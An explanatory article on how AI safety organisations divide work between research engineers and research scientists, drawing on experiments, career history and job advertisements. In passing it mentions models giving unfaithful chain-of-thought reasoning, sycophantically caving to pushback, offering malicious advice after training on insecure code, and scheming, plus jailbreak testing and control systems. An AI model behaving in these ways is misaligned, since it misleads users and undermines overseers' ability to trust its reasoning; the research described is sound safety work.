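# How AI safety teams divide work between research engineers and research scientists

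## What do research engineers and research scientists do?

AI safety research studies whether AI systems behave as people intend, and how to make them do so. Much of it is experimental. Researchers put a model, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in a situation they have chosen, record what it does, and compare that with what they would expect if some claim about the model were true. This is called empirical alignment research, and it takes two kinds of ability. One is picking a question worth answering and working out what evidence would answer it. The other is writing and running the software, usually a lot of it, that produces the evidence.

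Labs tend to call the people they hire for the first ability "research scientists" and those they hire for the second "research engineers". People disagree about how much the two jobs differ, and the disagreement is easier to follow after looking at the work involved in one fairly small experiment.

### One experiment from start to finish

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Safety researchers would like to catch bad reasoning or bad intentions by reading this text, called a chain of thought. That only works if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Earlier studies had found unfaithful reasoning, but mostly by planting a misleading hint in the model's prompt and showing that the model followed the hint without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak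 and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models are also unfaithful on ordinary questions without planted hints.

After choosing the question, the team had to design a test. Nobody can directly observe a model's real reasoning, so they looked for indirect evidence in its answers to pairs of mirror-image questions. One pair asks whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Exactly one answer must be yes, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to both. In its first response, it placed the river in India and the salt flat in Argentina and based its answer on their hemispheres. The reasoning in its second response was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

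A single error proves little, so the team counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions, the model favored yes or no by at least 5% across all similar questions, and its errors went in the direction it favored. The last two conditions help distinguish systematic bias from ignorance of geography.

The team then wrote the code, starting from an existing dataset of facts about places, books, films and people. Their programs looked up true values on the web, dropped names that could refer to more than one thing, paired items whose values were far enough apart, and used a language model to throw out ambiguous questions. This left 4,834 pairs. To run the experiment, the team wrote more code to put every question to 15 models ten times each, for about 1.45 million replies, and to have another language model mark each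 reply as yes, no or unclear.

Checking the data changed the result substantially. In early versions, the share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% across models. The team read several dozen questions per category by hand, found some where the same answer to both versions was defensible, and tightened the filter. After five rounds of this, the range had fallen to between 0.04% and 13.5%. Skipping this tedious work would have led the team to report that every model in the study was unfaithful on at least 3% of pairs, a large overestimate for the best models.

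Arcuschin and colleagues then had to interpret the results and address a rival explanation, that reversing a question might just change which facts the model recalls. They found that in a typical model, about 18% of the unfaithful pairs showed a switch of argument with no change in the facts, which faulty recall cannot explain. Faulty recall could still explain most of the rest, and the team acknowledge that they have not settled which way the causation runs.

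The finished paper's contribution statement, which describes what each author did, lists both Arcuschin and Janiak as doing "engineering and research" on this experiment, while more senior colleagues advised. It also records that Janiak found the yes-yes and no-no pattern was stronger than the biases the team had first suspected, so the team changed its question after seeing some data. Such changes are normal. MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, teaches newcomers that a project starts with exploration and then moves to testing hypotheses and distilling the results for readers.

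### Who leads which stage

Laboratories hire research engineers mainly for their ability to build and run the software that experiments need, though research engineers often help design and interpret the experiments too. Laboratories hire research scientists mainly for their ability to choose questions, design experiments and interpret results, usually on the basis of their publications. A hybrid researcher-engineer takes a project from question to code to conclusion, whatever their job title. Arcuschin and Janiak both look like hybrids on the mirror-image experiment.

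The word "mainly" matters in those definitions because the two roles can overlap. Chip Huyen's *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, part of a guide to machine learning interviews, starts with the conventional distinction that, loosely speaking, scientists come up with original ideas and engineers set up and run the experiments for them. Scientist posts, unlike engineer posts, typically require a PhD or first-author papers at leading conferences. But Huyen immediately qualifies much of this, adding that on some teams the roles do not differ because everyone both has ideas and implements them. Huyen also thinks a research scientist should be an engineer first. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for people entering AI safety, likewise distinguishes between designing experiments and making them runnable, and warns that the split varies widely between organisations.

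In *The AI Roles Continuum*, Piskala (2026) tried to map the overlap between the roles using job descriptions and careers pages from large AI companies. Piskala classes experiment design and analysis as core work for scientists and as something engineers do with the team. Sound software practice is classed as core work for engineers and as variable among scientists. This evidence is fairly thin because, as Piskala acknowledges, public job descriptions can be aspirational. Still, the three accounts agree well enough to support a rough sketch of a team that keeps the roles apart. The last column is partly inference.

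| Stage | Usual lead | What the other role adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Scientist | Engineers know which questions the existing tools can answer cheaply |
| Designing the test | Scientist | Engineers know what the code will really measure |
| Building the code | Engineer | Scientists often write the first prototype |
| Running it | Engineer | Scientists decide when early results call for a new plan |
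| Checking the data | No settled lead | Both need to read the raw output |
| Interpreting | Scientist | Engineers can spot results that come from a quirk of the code |
| Writing up | Scientist | Engineers describe the methods and are sometimes co-authors |

The unsettled row is somewhat worrying because details that look like engineering can decide the scientific result. For example, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited a standard test of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give in when a user pushes back. The test's makers had reported that models cave more when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. But in the milder versions of the test, the "before" message named an answer and the "after" message did not. When Gupta and colleagues made both messages name one, the finding reversed in three of the five model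 set-ups they tried.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, reported a similar case, in which the result depended on one number in the code, the maximum length of the model's reply. Lee asked models a question and then challenged the answer with "Are you sure?". When Qwen3-8B had at most 96 tokens (roughly, word fragments) in which to respond, the challenge lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points. With 1,024 tokens, the challenge raised accuracy by 3.8 points, because the model had room to notice its mistakes. Lee also withdrew a seemingly high similarity score of 0.785 between two patterns inside a model, after a check with randomly shuffled labels produced scores of 0.6 to 0.9. Lee worked alone, and so both set the reply limit and interpreted the results. On a divided team, an engineer could easily choose such a limit to save computing time, and the scientist might never hear about it.

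### Neighbouring jobs

Several other jobs involve much the same programming for a different purpose. Piskala describes a machine-learning engineer as someone who turns a working model into a dependable service, with attention to speed, memory and monitoring, whereas a research engineer's work is meant to produce a finding. An infrastructure engineer builds systems that many projects share, as in Anthropic's *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools* post. If the mirror-image study had been done in a large laboratory, an infrastructure engineer might have maintained the system that handles a million requests, and a research engineer would have written the code that generates and filters the questions.

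People in implementation roles turn a safety technique into part of a production system. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, suggest penalising a model during training whenever it gives the same answer to both halves of a mirror-image pair. Trying that on a test model would be research, while getting it into the model a company sells would be implementation, which could well be harder. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, explained in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that a production model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, from following instructions to answering quickly in many languages, and that a change made for safety can upset any of them. For this work, Shah wants people who are happy to "do the obvious thing and land it". They still need some research skill to build good evaluations of whether the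 technique works.

### Task, skill and rank

Job titles add to the confusion because a title can refer to the tasks a person does, the skill the employer hired for, or rank and pay, and these often don't match. Piskala cites a newly hired research scientist at Meta whose interview was essentially for software engineering and whose job was mostly writing backend software and tools.

At Anthropic, a person's title seems to depend mainly on their skills and which interview they took. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, says that engineers there do lots of research and researchers do lots of engineering. It advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews.

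Huyen is referring to rank when calling the different titles mainly a product of bureaucracy. Scientists are supposed to have more academic clout and often earn more. One candidate told Huyen about choosing a startup over a large technology company because the startup offered the title of research scientist instead of research engineer. Some employers avoid the issue by using a common title. According to *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), Google DeepMind's safety team thinks of everyone as a "member of technical staff" with more of an engineer or a scientist "flavour".

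Keeping the three apart helps when reading arguments about this subject. When people say that safety teams need more engineers, they normally mean more engineering skill, which giving more people the title would not provide.

### Why some experiments need more engineering than others

The mirror-image study needed relatively little engineering, because its main experiment only sent text to models and collected the replies. Doing this at scale still takes some care. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez recommend that alignment researchers learn the Python tools for handling many requests at once, since Hughes often needs to run thousands at the same time.

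Studies that train models need more engineering than studies that only prompt them. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) gave models extra training on code with security holes and found that the models began to offer malicious advice on unrelated subjects. To show that the insecure code was responsible, they also had to train comparison models, some on secure code and some on insecure code with a harmless educational purpose. Each comparison required another training run, with its own data to prepare and its own potential errors, whereas a control condition in a prompting study may only require another sentence in a file. The amount of engineering can vary this much within a single job. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists among its typical projects both writing scripts and prompts to produce test questions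 and running reinforcement learning experiments (training by trial and reward) with several models at once.

To read a model's internal activity, researchers need the model itself and must capture its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which also examines faithfulness, researchers used small classifiers called probes to read a model's final answer from its activations while it was still writing its reasoning. One of their models, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far too many for a single chip. Some of this work needs more infrastructure. Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Interpretability* describes pipelines that collect and shuffle petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of activations, and a tool called Garcon that lets researchers inspect a large model from an ordinary notebook.

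Size probably matters at least as much as the type of study, though. Lee also read activations at every layer, but on a laptop with an 8-gigabyte graphics chip, using only compressed models of at most 8 billion parameters. This small set-up limited how Lee could test whether adjusting the activations cured sycophancy. Letting the model reply freely in every trial would have taken too much computing, so most of the screening used answers with no room for reasoning. Lee's own results had shown that a similar condition, with short replies, was misleading.

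## How did the research engineer role arise and reach safety research?

Lee's laptop study is unusual today, but in 2012 a machine of roughly that size was enough for frontier research. Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, on two gaming graphics chips in one computer. Five years later, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go. OpenAI estimates that this took about 300,000 times as much computing as AlexNet. The research engineer role developed over those years, largely because experiments no longer fit on one machine.

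### Engineers at Google and OpenAI

Google combined research with engineering before neural networks grew large. Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012), in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research*, describe small teams that explored a research idea, wrote the software and then helped to run the resulting service. These teams usually wrote production code, or something close to it, from the first day. This avoided the delay of building a separate prototype and the need to hand it over to engineers, which other companies had found difficult. Engineering teams working on practical problems also produced some of Google's best-known research, including MapReduce, a way of processing data across many machines. Spector and colleagues concede that this arrangement probably favours incremental research. The paper is Google's description of itself and covers all of computer science, so it is only weak evidence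 about how the company's machine learning groups worked.

OpenAI, which opened at the end of 2015, hired engineers alongside researchers almost from the start. *Team update*, by Tang, Clark and Brockman, introduces Yaroslav Bulatov, who had built and trained large neural networks as an engineer at Google, and Catherine Olsson, who had left a PhD in computational neuroscience to go back to software.

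OpenAI's *Infrastructure for deep learning* (2016) called good infrastructure "a multiplier on progress". At that time, most of the engineering came late in a project, and one person could still find out alone whether an idea had any promise. As OpenAI described it, a researcher with a new idea would log in to one machine, run a script and ideally have a result within the hour. The researcher would then watch the model fail in as many ways as possible and fix what they could, which required tools for looking inside the model as well as summary statistics. Only ideas that still looked promising after this moved on to bigger datasets and more chips, with jobs that ran for days.

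Olsson's short slide deck *Engineering at OpenAI* (2017) listed what the engineers were building. Some made environments and datasets for AI systems to learn from, such as a robotics simulator. Others ran the computing cluster and wrote software that let a researcher train the same model on a laptop or on 100 graphics chips. Other projects covered tests, benchmarks and reproducibility. Olsson also told researchers that they had an engineering problem if their experiments were slow, repetitive, kept breaking, or worked only on toy problems.

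Not all of this work succeeded. Olsson worked on Universe, a system meant to turn any computer game into a training environment, but researchers never really adopted it. Olsson later explained that the games ran only in real time, when progress in reinforcement learning depended on running them faster, and that researchers could not be sure what reward signal a given game was feeding their agent. Olsson's next job was to measure the progress of an agent learning the team game Dota 2. The agent trained by playing against itself, so it always tied, and its score didn't show whether it was improving. Olsson's system loaded past versions of the agent, played them against each other and tracked how the win rates changed. This was a programming task, but it also involved deciding what would count as improvement, which people usually leave to scientists.

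In its job advertisement *Research engineer*, OpenAI asked for people who could build a massive distributed system and write bug-free machine learning code, and who would also work on "the science behind the algorithms". The reason it gave was that the best results increasingly came at massive scale.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues in *Nature of progress in deep learning* that computing infrastructure and software have held back the field for decades. Yann LeCun, who was training neural networks to read images in 1989, would have recognised nearly everything in AlexNet's design, so Karpathy is inclined to credit AlexNet's success in 2012 to the thousands of engineers who had made chips faster and cheaper in the intervening years. That seems broadly right as history, but most of those engineers worked for chip companies and never ran a machine learning experiment, so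 it supports the importance of engineering more than the importance of having research engineers on the team.

### The first research engineers on safety teams

AI safety was still mostly theoretical. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, studied questions such as how an ideal agent should make decisions, which required mathematics more than software.

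A few groups had begun to run experiments, though. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, published a way to train AI systems on human judgements. They used it to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is hard to score with a formula. The team showed people pairs of short clips, asked which was the better backflip, and trained the robot towards what people preferred, which took only a few hundred comparisons.

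OpenAI's safety team wanted to do the same with language, and in 2018 it hired Daniel Ziegler as its first research engineer. Ziegler and Olsson describe their work in the podcast interview *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Olsson had by then moved to Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Ziegler's job was to turn the scientists' ideas for training aligned systems into working prototypes and experiment with them. Christiano and another scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had been doing this work themselves, and handing it over gave them more time to think about the ideas. Ziegler estimated that about 75% of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's: writing models, running and tuning experiments, and fixing bugs. Scientists also kept up with the literature and came up with new research directions. Ziegler mostly followed their direction but often chose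 the next experiment.

The team had about six people. Most of its earlier projects had occupied one researcher, or "one researcher and a half", while the language project already had about four. The team had also just advertised for a software engineer with no machine learning experience to build a website for collecting human judgements, speed up the code and keep track of experiments. Ziegler thought that if the team had not hired him, it would have gone without a research engineer for at least another six months. He may not be the best judge of his own replaceability, but the advertisement for a software engineer suggests that the team was short of engineering help.

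Safety teams wanted engineers before large language models became the main object of study. Toy tasks like the backflip needed some engineering, and the planned move to language needed more.

### A route for software engineers

Ziegler had started a PhD at Stanford but went on leave after two weeks. Preparing for OpenAI's interview took about six weeks, while Wiblin estimated that the PhD would have taken four to seven years. This comparison attracted a lot of interest. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that produces the podcast, had published a reading list on AI safety in 2016 and a review of machine learning PhDs in 2017, but neither was written for working programmers who wanted a quick route into the field.

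80,000 Hours published the interview with a companion guide, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), which Olsson wrote with its staff. The guide assumes that the reader could already pass a software engineering interview at Google. It recommends learning the basics of machine learning and then spending at least 200 hours writing and debugging well-known algorithms. According to the guide, readers don't need new ideas or long reading lists, and they don't need to focus on safety at this stage.

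Ziegler's own preparation was the model for this. Ziegler and a housemate read 20 to 30 papers on reinforcement learning, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it. They then rebuilt a handful of the main algorithms, taking two to ten days on each. They kept working on one until it nearly matched OpenAI's published version, which required searching OpenAI's code for small details such as how it rescaled the input. Ziegler later wished for a little more time on the mathematics.

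According to the guide, MIRI and Ought would take software engineers without machine learning experience. Ought was a small organisation that was testing whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. Two safety teams at DeepMind were looking for research engineers with machine learning experience, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley wanted some for visits of one or two years. The guide also mentioned research engineering jobs outside safety at other industry laboratories, but said these would probably be harder to get.

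Six weeks is a misleading figure for most people, however. Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT, done strong undergraduate research on proving software correct, and got into Stanford's PhD programme with almost no background in machine learning. His case shows that a very good programmer could learn machine learning quickly. Olsson added that only some safety problems were ready for engineers, and that others were still too poorly defined for anyone but an experienced researcher to make progress on them.

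### GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a large enough model could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. They describe their method as a "relatively straightforward" enlargement of the previous model, GPT-2. Almost all the difficulty lay in testing this simple idea.

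A small prototype would have been misleading. In one test, the model had to supply the last word of a passage. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy by almost 20% in the smallest model but raised it by 10% in the largest. A researcher who followed the 2016 procedure, using one machine and getting a result within the hour, could reasonably have dropped the idea.

GPT-3 was far too large to fit on one chip. At two bytes each, its parameters take up about 350 gigabytes, and the Nvidia V100 chips that OpenAI used hold at most 32. Training needs much more memory for intermediate results. The team therefore put different layers on different chips and also split the individual matrix multiplications within a layer. Engineers who ran the cluster supported the team and dealt with problems that most programmers never meet. One of them, in OpenAI's *Discovering the minutiae of backend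 systems*, mentions tying system processes to particular processors so that they would not disturb the research jobs.

Preparing the training data required its own software. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from the web. They trained a classifier to select pages that resembled good reference text and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. They also tried to delete any passages that appeared in the tests they planned to use, since a model that has seen the answers will score higher than it should. A bug made this filter fail on long documents such as books. In a small study, fixing the mistake would have taken an afternoon. By the time the team found the bug, retraining a model this large would have cost too much, so they measured the effect as well as they could and dropped several tests that the training data had almost completely covered.

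In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, an essay from inside Anthropic, Jones (2021) argues that research and engineering had merged, on the grounds that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were both engineers. The paper includes a long contribution statement, and OpenAI's press statement, also titled *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gives the authors' job titles at the time. The table compares contributions and job titles for the four people whom the paper marks as equal first contributors, and for two others.

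| Author | Job, according to OpenAI | Main work, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Researcher on efficient scaling | Built the large models and training infrastructure, ran training experiments, helped write the paper |
| Benjamin Mann | Software engineer | The same building and training work, plus collecting and filtering the data |
| Nick Ryder | Researcher on systems and scaling | Built the large models, ran training experiments, helped write the paper |
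| Melanie Subbiah | No title given | Built the test tasks and the software to run them |
| Prafulla Dhariwal | Research scientist | Wrote an early version of the code and the memory optimisations |
| Daniel Ziegler | Research engineer | Helped build the large models and training infrastructure |

Jones is right about the work, since Brown and Mann did mostly engineering and were listed first on one of the most influential papers in the field. Jones is half right about titles, because Mann was a software engineer but OpenAI called Brown a researcher. The episode note for the Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025) calls Brown "a self-taught engineer", and his colleagues may well have seen him that way too. Dhariwal is perhaps a better example of the merger, as a research scientist whose main listed contributions were code and memory savings.

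The contribution statement also limits what can be concluded from the example. It credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving and using scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and data) to help decide how big to make it. It credits Alec Radford with first showing that language models could learn from examples in a prompt. It ends, "Dario Amodei designed and led the research." Engineers were listed first among the authors, but the project was a very expensive bet, and people doing recognisably scientific work had given OpenAI its reasons to make it. Amodei, who had led the safety team when it hired Ziegler, is also listed among those who wrote the training infrastructure.

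### After GPT-3

Safety researchers now had a model capable enough to show some of the problems they had been predicting. Brown, Mann, Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei were among the founders of Anthropic in 2021, and they brought the habit of treating a large training run as a research instrument. Redwood Research, a new non-profit, was also training language models for safety experiments. Jones's appeal for engineers that November listed both organisations as places to apply, along with the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI.

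The career advice changed quickly. In February 2022, the 80,000 Hours career review *Software engineering* (Hilton, 2022) reported a shortage of software engineers in AI safety research. That month, 80,000 Hours also added a note to the 2018 guide saying that the need seemed greater than before and that applicants could get by with less knowledge of AI safety than Olsson had implied. The note is not really separate evidence of the need, since the example it gives is Jones's essay.

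Engineers interested in AI safety often found little information about the work. In *Concerns about AI safety career change*, a software engineer who had worried about AI since 2016 describes spending about 15 hours reading about the field and its employers, and finding only two articles and a problem profile on engineers' work, all from 80,000 Hours. Courses partly filled the gap. Redwood ran a machine learning bootcamp for people interested in alignment, and the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) later offered similar training in London. Participants in both wrote and debugged the standard algorithms themselves, much as Ziegler and a housemate had done in 2018, but with teachers and a timetable.

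## How do safety organisations divide the work today?

An engineer who finished one of these courses in 2026 could apply to safety teams for posts called research engineer, software engineer, evaluations engineer or member of technical staff. These titles are a poor guide to the work. Teams differ more usefully in when engineers join a project and who uses their code, which gives roughly four arrangements. In the first, scientists build a prototype and hand it to engineers. In the second, an engineer works inside each project from the start. In the third, a platform team builds tools for every project. In the fourth, the same people, called hybrids, do both the research and the engineering. Most of the larger organisations use several arrangements at once.

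Most of the evidence about who does what comes from job advertisements. These may describe the role an organisation hopes to fill rather than the work its staff do, so staff accounts deserve more weight where they exist.

### How a project moves through each arrangement

If the mirror-image experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues had been run as a hand-off, a scientist would have written a rough script, tried a few hundred pairs on one model and looked for a pattern. If the pattern held up, engineers would have rebuilt the script to handle all 15 models and over a million replies, then sent back the results. The scientist would have spent little time on software, but each of the study's five rounds of checking would have required another exchange between the two groups.

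An embedded engineer would have been present when the team decided what counted as an unfaithful pair. The engineer could have started on the code while the scientist was still drafting questions, and both would have read the first replies and argued about the odd ones.

With a platform team, the scientist would write the questions and the scoring rule, then run them on software that already sends requests, retries the ones that fail and stores the transcripts. The platform engineers might never learn what the experiment was about, and would get involved only if it needed something their software lacked, such as support for a new model.

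The actual study was the work of hybrids, so whoever noticed a problem in the data could go and fix the code.

### Hand-offs to production

Safety teams seem to hand work off mainly at the end of the research, when a technique is due to go into a product. Google DeepMind's job advert *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* describes an implementation role of this kind. Applicants need five years of software development and three of testing, maintaining or launching products. Ideally, they have already taken safety defences from a research concept to large-scale production. The company would also like a PhD, publications or equivalent experience, presumably because whoever receives a research prototype has to understand it.

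This fits what Rohin Shah said in the December 2025 interview about wanting different people for production work. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, has also found that frontier companies separate research from implementation roles. The separation is not complete, though. According to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), at least some people on Shah's own team research new alignment methods and also build control systems (safeguards meant to hold even if an AI agent is misaligned) and put them into production. They then work with product teams to check that the products use the research correctly. In its hiring post the same month, the team expected a growing share of its effort to go into implementation.

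### Engineers inside projects

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has engineers work alongside its scientists. According to its *Research Engineer, AISI* advertisement, engineers help turn research questions into experiments and prototypes, whereas in a hand-off the scientist would build the prototype alone. The engineers also test and document the code so that others can reproduce the results, and contribute to new evaluations and published reports.

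FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute with more than 40 staff, places engineers in "research pods", groups that stay together as their projects change. According to its *Research Engineer* posting, engineers implement machine learning algorithms, run experiments and analyse the results. They also write up the work with the scientists, and FAR.AI credits them as authors. They can propose research directions and choose a pod that suits their interests. Staying in one pod presumably lets an engineer get to know its subject rather than start afresh with every paper. A *Senior Research Engineer* also mentors colleagues and helps them solve technical problems.

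### Platform teams

The AI Security Institute also has a platform group, the Core Technology Team, which is made up of several teams that build tools for all of the institute's research. Its *Software Engineer* post is in this group. The teams maintain Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models, and host models with downloadable weights for researchers. One engineer might add a safe way for a model to run code it has written. Another might have to fix Inspect during a testing exercise because a company has changed the interface to its model. The engineers sometimes design infrastructure for a single project too, which makes their role close to that of an embedded engineer.

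METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has a platform team too. In March 2026, it advertised for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years of experience in cloud computing to look after systems that run many thousands of separate test environments at once (METR, 2026). The engineer would also set up accounts for new employees and be the first point of contact for technical support. In the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of technical staff at METR, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations and says that METR has built its own cloud platform on top of it.

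Anthropic's research tools post belongs here too.

### Hybrids

Anthropic wants people on its alignment science team to do both science and engineering. It tells applicants, "You could describe yourself as both a scientist and an engineer." It gives all applicants the same list of typical projects, which includes building tools to test jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and contributing ideas, figures and writing to papers. The company also wants people who will take on work outside their job description when needed, which would make any formal division hard to maintain.

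According to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, everyone on the team is supposed to contribute to both research and engineering and be strong in both. Shah's team is slightly less strict. Some of its roles depend more on engineering, but its researchers still have to be fairly skilled engineers.

Some smaller organisations hardly distinguish the roles. Redwood Research has one category for technical staff and wants experience of both machine learning and software engineering. According to its *Member of Technical Staff*, these people think through the threats that AI might pose, analyse countermeasures and communicate the results. At the Center for AI Safety, the *Senior Research Engineer* (2026) owns projects "from premise to publication" with some input from an adviser. Elsewhere that would be a scientist's job. Outside safety, the *Senior Research Engineer,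 Olmo + Molmo* at Ai2, a non-profit that builds open models, also scopes and leads research projects.

METR's technical staff share a title but still specialise. METR used to advertise separately for research scientists and research engineers, but in March 2026 it merged applications for its various research posts into "Member of Technical Staff". For the *Member of Technical Staff, Research* role, it groups the skills it wants into research science, research execution and software engineering, with research management added for people who will lead a group. Applicants don't need all of them, and METR doesn't expect narrowly focused researchers to do much software engineering. For the *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* role, METR requires strong software engineering and considers research taste only nice to have. The merger mostly seems to have let METR decide later which of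 these two fairly different jobs a candidate should do.

### Paired and separate advertisements

A "Research Engineer / Scientist" advertisement can describe one job or two. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* posting, which closed in June 2026, describes two jobs on a team that studies whether tests of AI models can be trusted when the models may notice they are being tested. Scientists propose and design experiments, analyse the results and are responsible for the evidence through to the written report. They need research taste and must be able to find flaws in safety claims and write research code. Engineers build the systems that let everyone work faster, which requires production-quality code and an understanding of what scientists need. The institute welcomes applicants anywhere between the two roles, but asks them on the application form which role they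 lean towards.

Anthropic's alignment science posting and Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* posting (2025) each list one job under two titles. Apollo tests whether AI models scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. It wanted applicants who could design experiments, think of rival explanations for a result, write clearly and build software. It would offer either title, depending on the candidate's preference and strengths.

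A few months earlier, in May 2025, Apollo Research had advertised for engineers alone in *Evals Software Engineer*. The essential requirement was experience of writing production-quality Python. Designing experiments and testing rival explanations were not among the requirements, and an interest in AI safety was only a bonus. The engineer's goals for the first year included building the software that researchers use to run and analyse tests, and helping researchers with debugging so that they could concentrate on their own research. In the paired advertisement, by contrast, whoever gets the job is a researcher, even with "engineer" in the title.

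Separate advertisements don't always put engineers in a supporting role, however. Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* (November 2025) describes a job testing unreleased models for AI companies. Apollo carries out a testing campaign about every two weeks, with thousands of runs across hundreds of test environments. The engineer runs the tests and uses AI to help search the transcripts for behaviour that nobody has seen before. The engineer then runs follow-up experiments, reports to the model's developer and answers the developer's questions. Much of the engineer's work is therefore scientific interpretation, done to a tight deadline.

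Even on one team, the title "research engineer" can cover both kinds of job. Anthropic's Discovery team, which is trying to build an AI scientist and is not a safety team, has advertised two jobs with that title. For *Research Engineer, Discovery*, Anthropic wanted someone with at least six years of infrastructure engineering experience. For *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team*, it wanted someone with at least eight years of machine learning research experience who was comfortable sorting good research ideas from bad ones.

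### Doctorates and hiring tests

Few of these employers insist on a doctorate. FAR.AI comes closest, because its *Research Scientist* role requires a PhD or several years of research experience, and experience leading research projects or playing a senior role in them. Its engineers don't need these qualifications, and FAR.AI encourages good software engineers who are new to machine learning to apply. Yet candidates for both roles take the same 72-minute programming test, have two interviews with technical staff and do a paid trial of up to a week.

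These tests are probably better evidence than the job descriptions, because an employer that rejects scientists for failing a programming test must mean it when it says scientists should also be engineers. The tests that organisations describe in detail are mostly designed to resemble the job. Apollo says its technical interviews closely resemble the work, and both Apollo and Google DeepMind have dropped the puzzle-style coding questions that are common at software companies. METR's *Careers* page describes take-home tests and an in-person trial of about two days. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page mentions a short written statement and, for technical roles, assessments such as take-home coding tests.

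| Organisation | Titles in its advertisements | Doctorate | How it tests candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | Research Engineer / Scientist | No; bachelor's degree or equivalent experience | All interviews in Python |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety | Research Engineer, but thinks of everyone as a member of technical staff | No; bachelor's degree or equivalent experience | Short screening interview, about four longer ones, then team matching |
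| AI Security Institute, model transparency | Research Engineer / Research Scientist | Not among the requirements | Technical assessment, then research, behavioural and final interviews |
| METR | Member of Technical Staff | Not among the requirements | Some or all of: code screen, take-home tests, interviews, two-day trial |
| Apollo Research | Research Scientist / Engineer, Software Engineer, Evaluations Engineer | No formal background needed | Take-home test of about 2.5 hours, three technical interviews, interview with the chief executive |
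| FAR.AI | Research Engineer, Research Scientist | Scientists only, or several years of research | Programming test, two interviews, paid trial |

Some titles change after hiring. Google DeepMind advertises for a "Research Engineer" on its AGI safety team, but the posts are formally for research scientists and software engineers. Apollo Research's staff page now lists technical employees as members of technical staff, although its job adverts still used the titles "scientist" and "engineer" in late 2025.

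Some employers have also begun to test how well candidates use AI. Google DeepMind allows coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) in all engineering interviews for its safety team, and expects most candidates who don't use them to fail. The AI Security Institute wants both scientists and engineers to be able to supervise AI agents and check their work.

### Piskala's continuum

Piskala's position paper from January 2026 arranges the job titles along a line from inventing new methods to putting finished ones into products. Research scientists are at the inventing end, followed by research engineers, then applied scientists (a title that Amazon and Microsoft give to people who adapt research for products) and machine-learning engineers, although the roles overlap. Piskala thinks frontier laboratories lean towards research, while companies that build products on top of their models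 hire far more people at the engineering end.

Piskala uses an example from the research engineer Akihiro Matsukawa to show why the roles overlap. When many machines train a model together, they must keep exchanging updates, which takes time. A team could speed up the exchange with better systems software, or it could change the training method so that the machines exchange updates less often and correct for the difference. Choosing between these options takes some knowledge of both systems and machine learning.

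The continuum fits the AI Security Institute's paired advertisement well, since applicants there choose a point between two roles. It fits METR's infrastructure engineer less well, because running cloud systems and managing accounts isn't obviously part of either inventing methods or shipping products. A single line also makes it hard to distinguish a hybrid who is excellent at both research and engineering from someone who is middling at both, which would matter a lot to a team deciding whom to hire.

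The larger limit is that Piskala relied on public job advertisements and company statements, and did not measure whether organisations with blurred roles get better results, so the paper's claim that they work faster is a hypothesis. Piskala also restricts the claims to 2024 and 2025. Public sources can disagree even about titles. In Piskala's account, all of Anthropic's technical staff share the title "Member of Technical Staff", but the company advertises for research engineers and scientists. Both could be true if Anthropic recruits under one set of titles and uses another for its staff.

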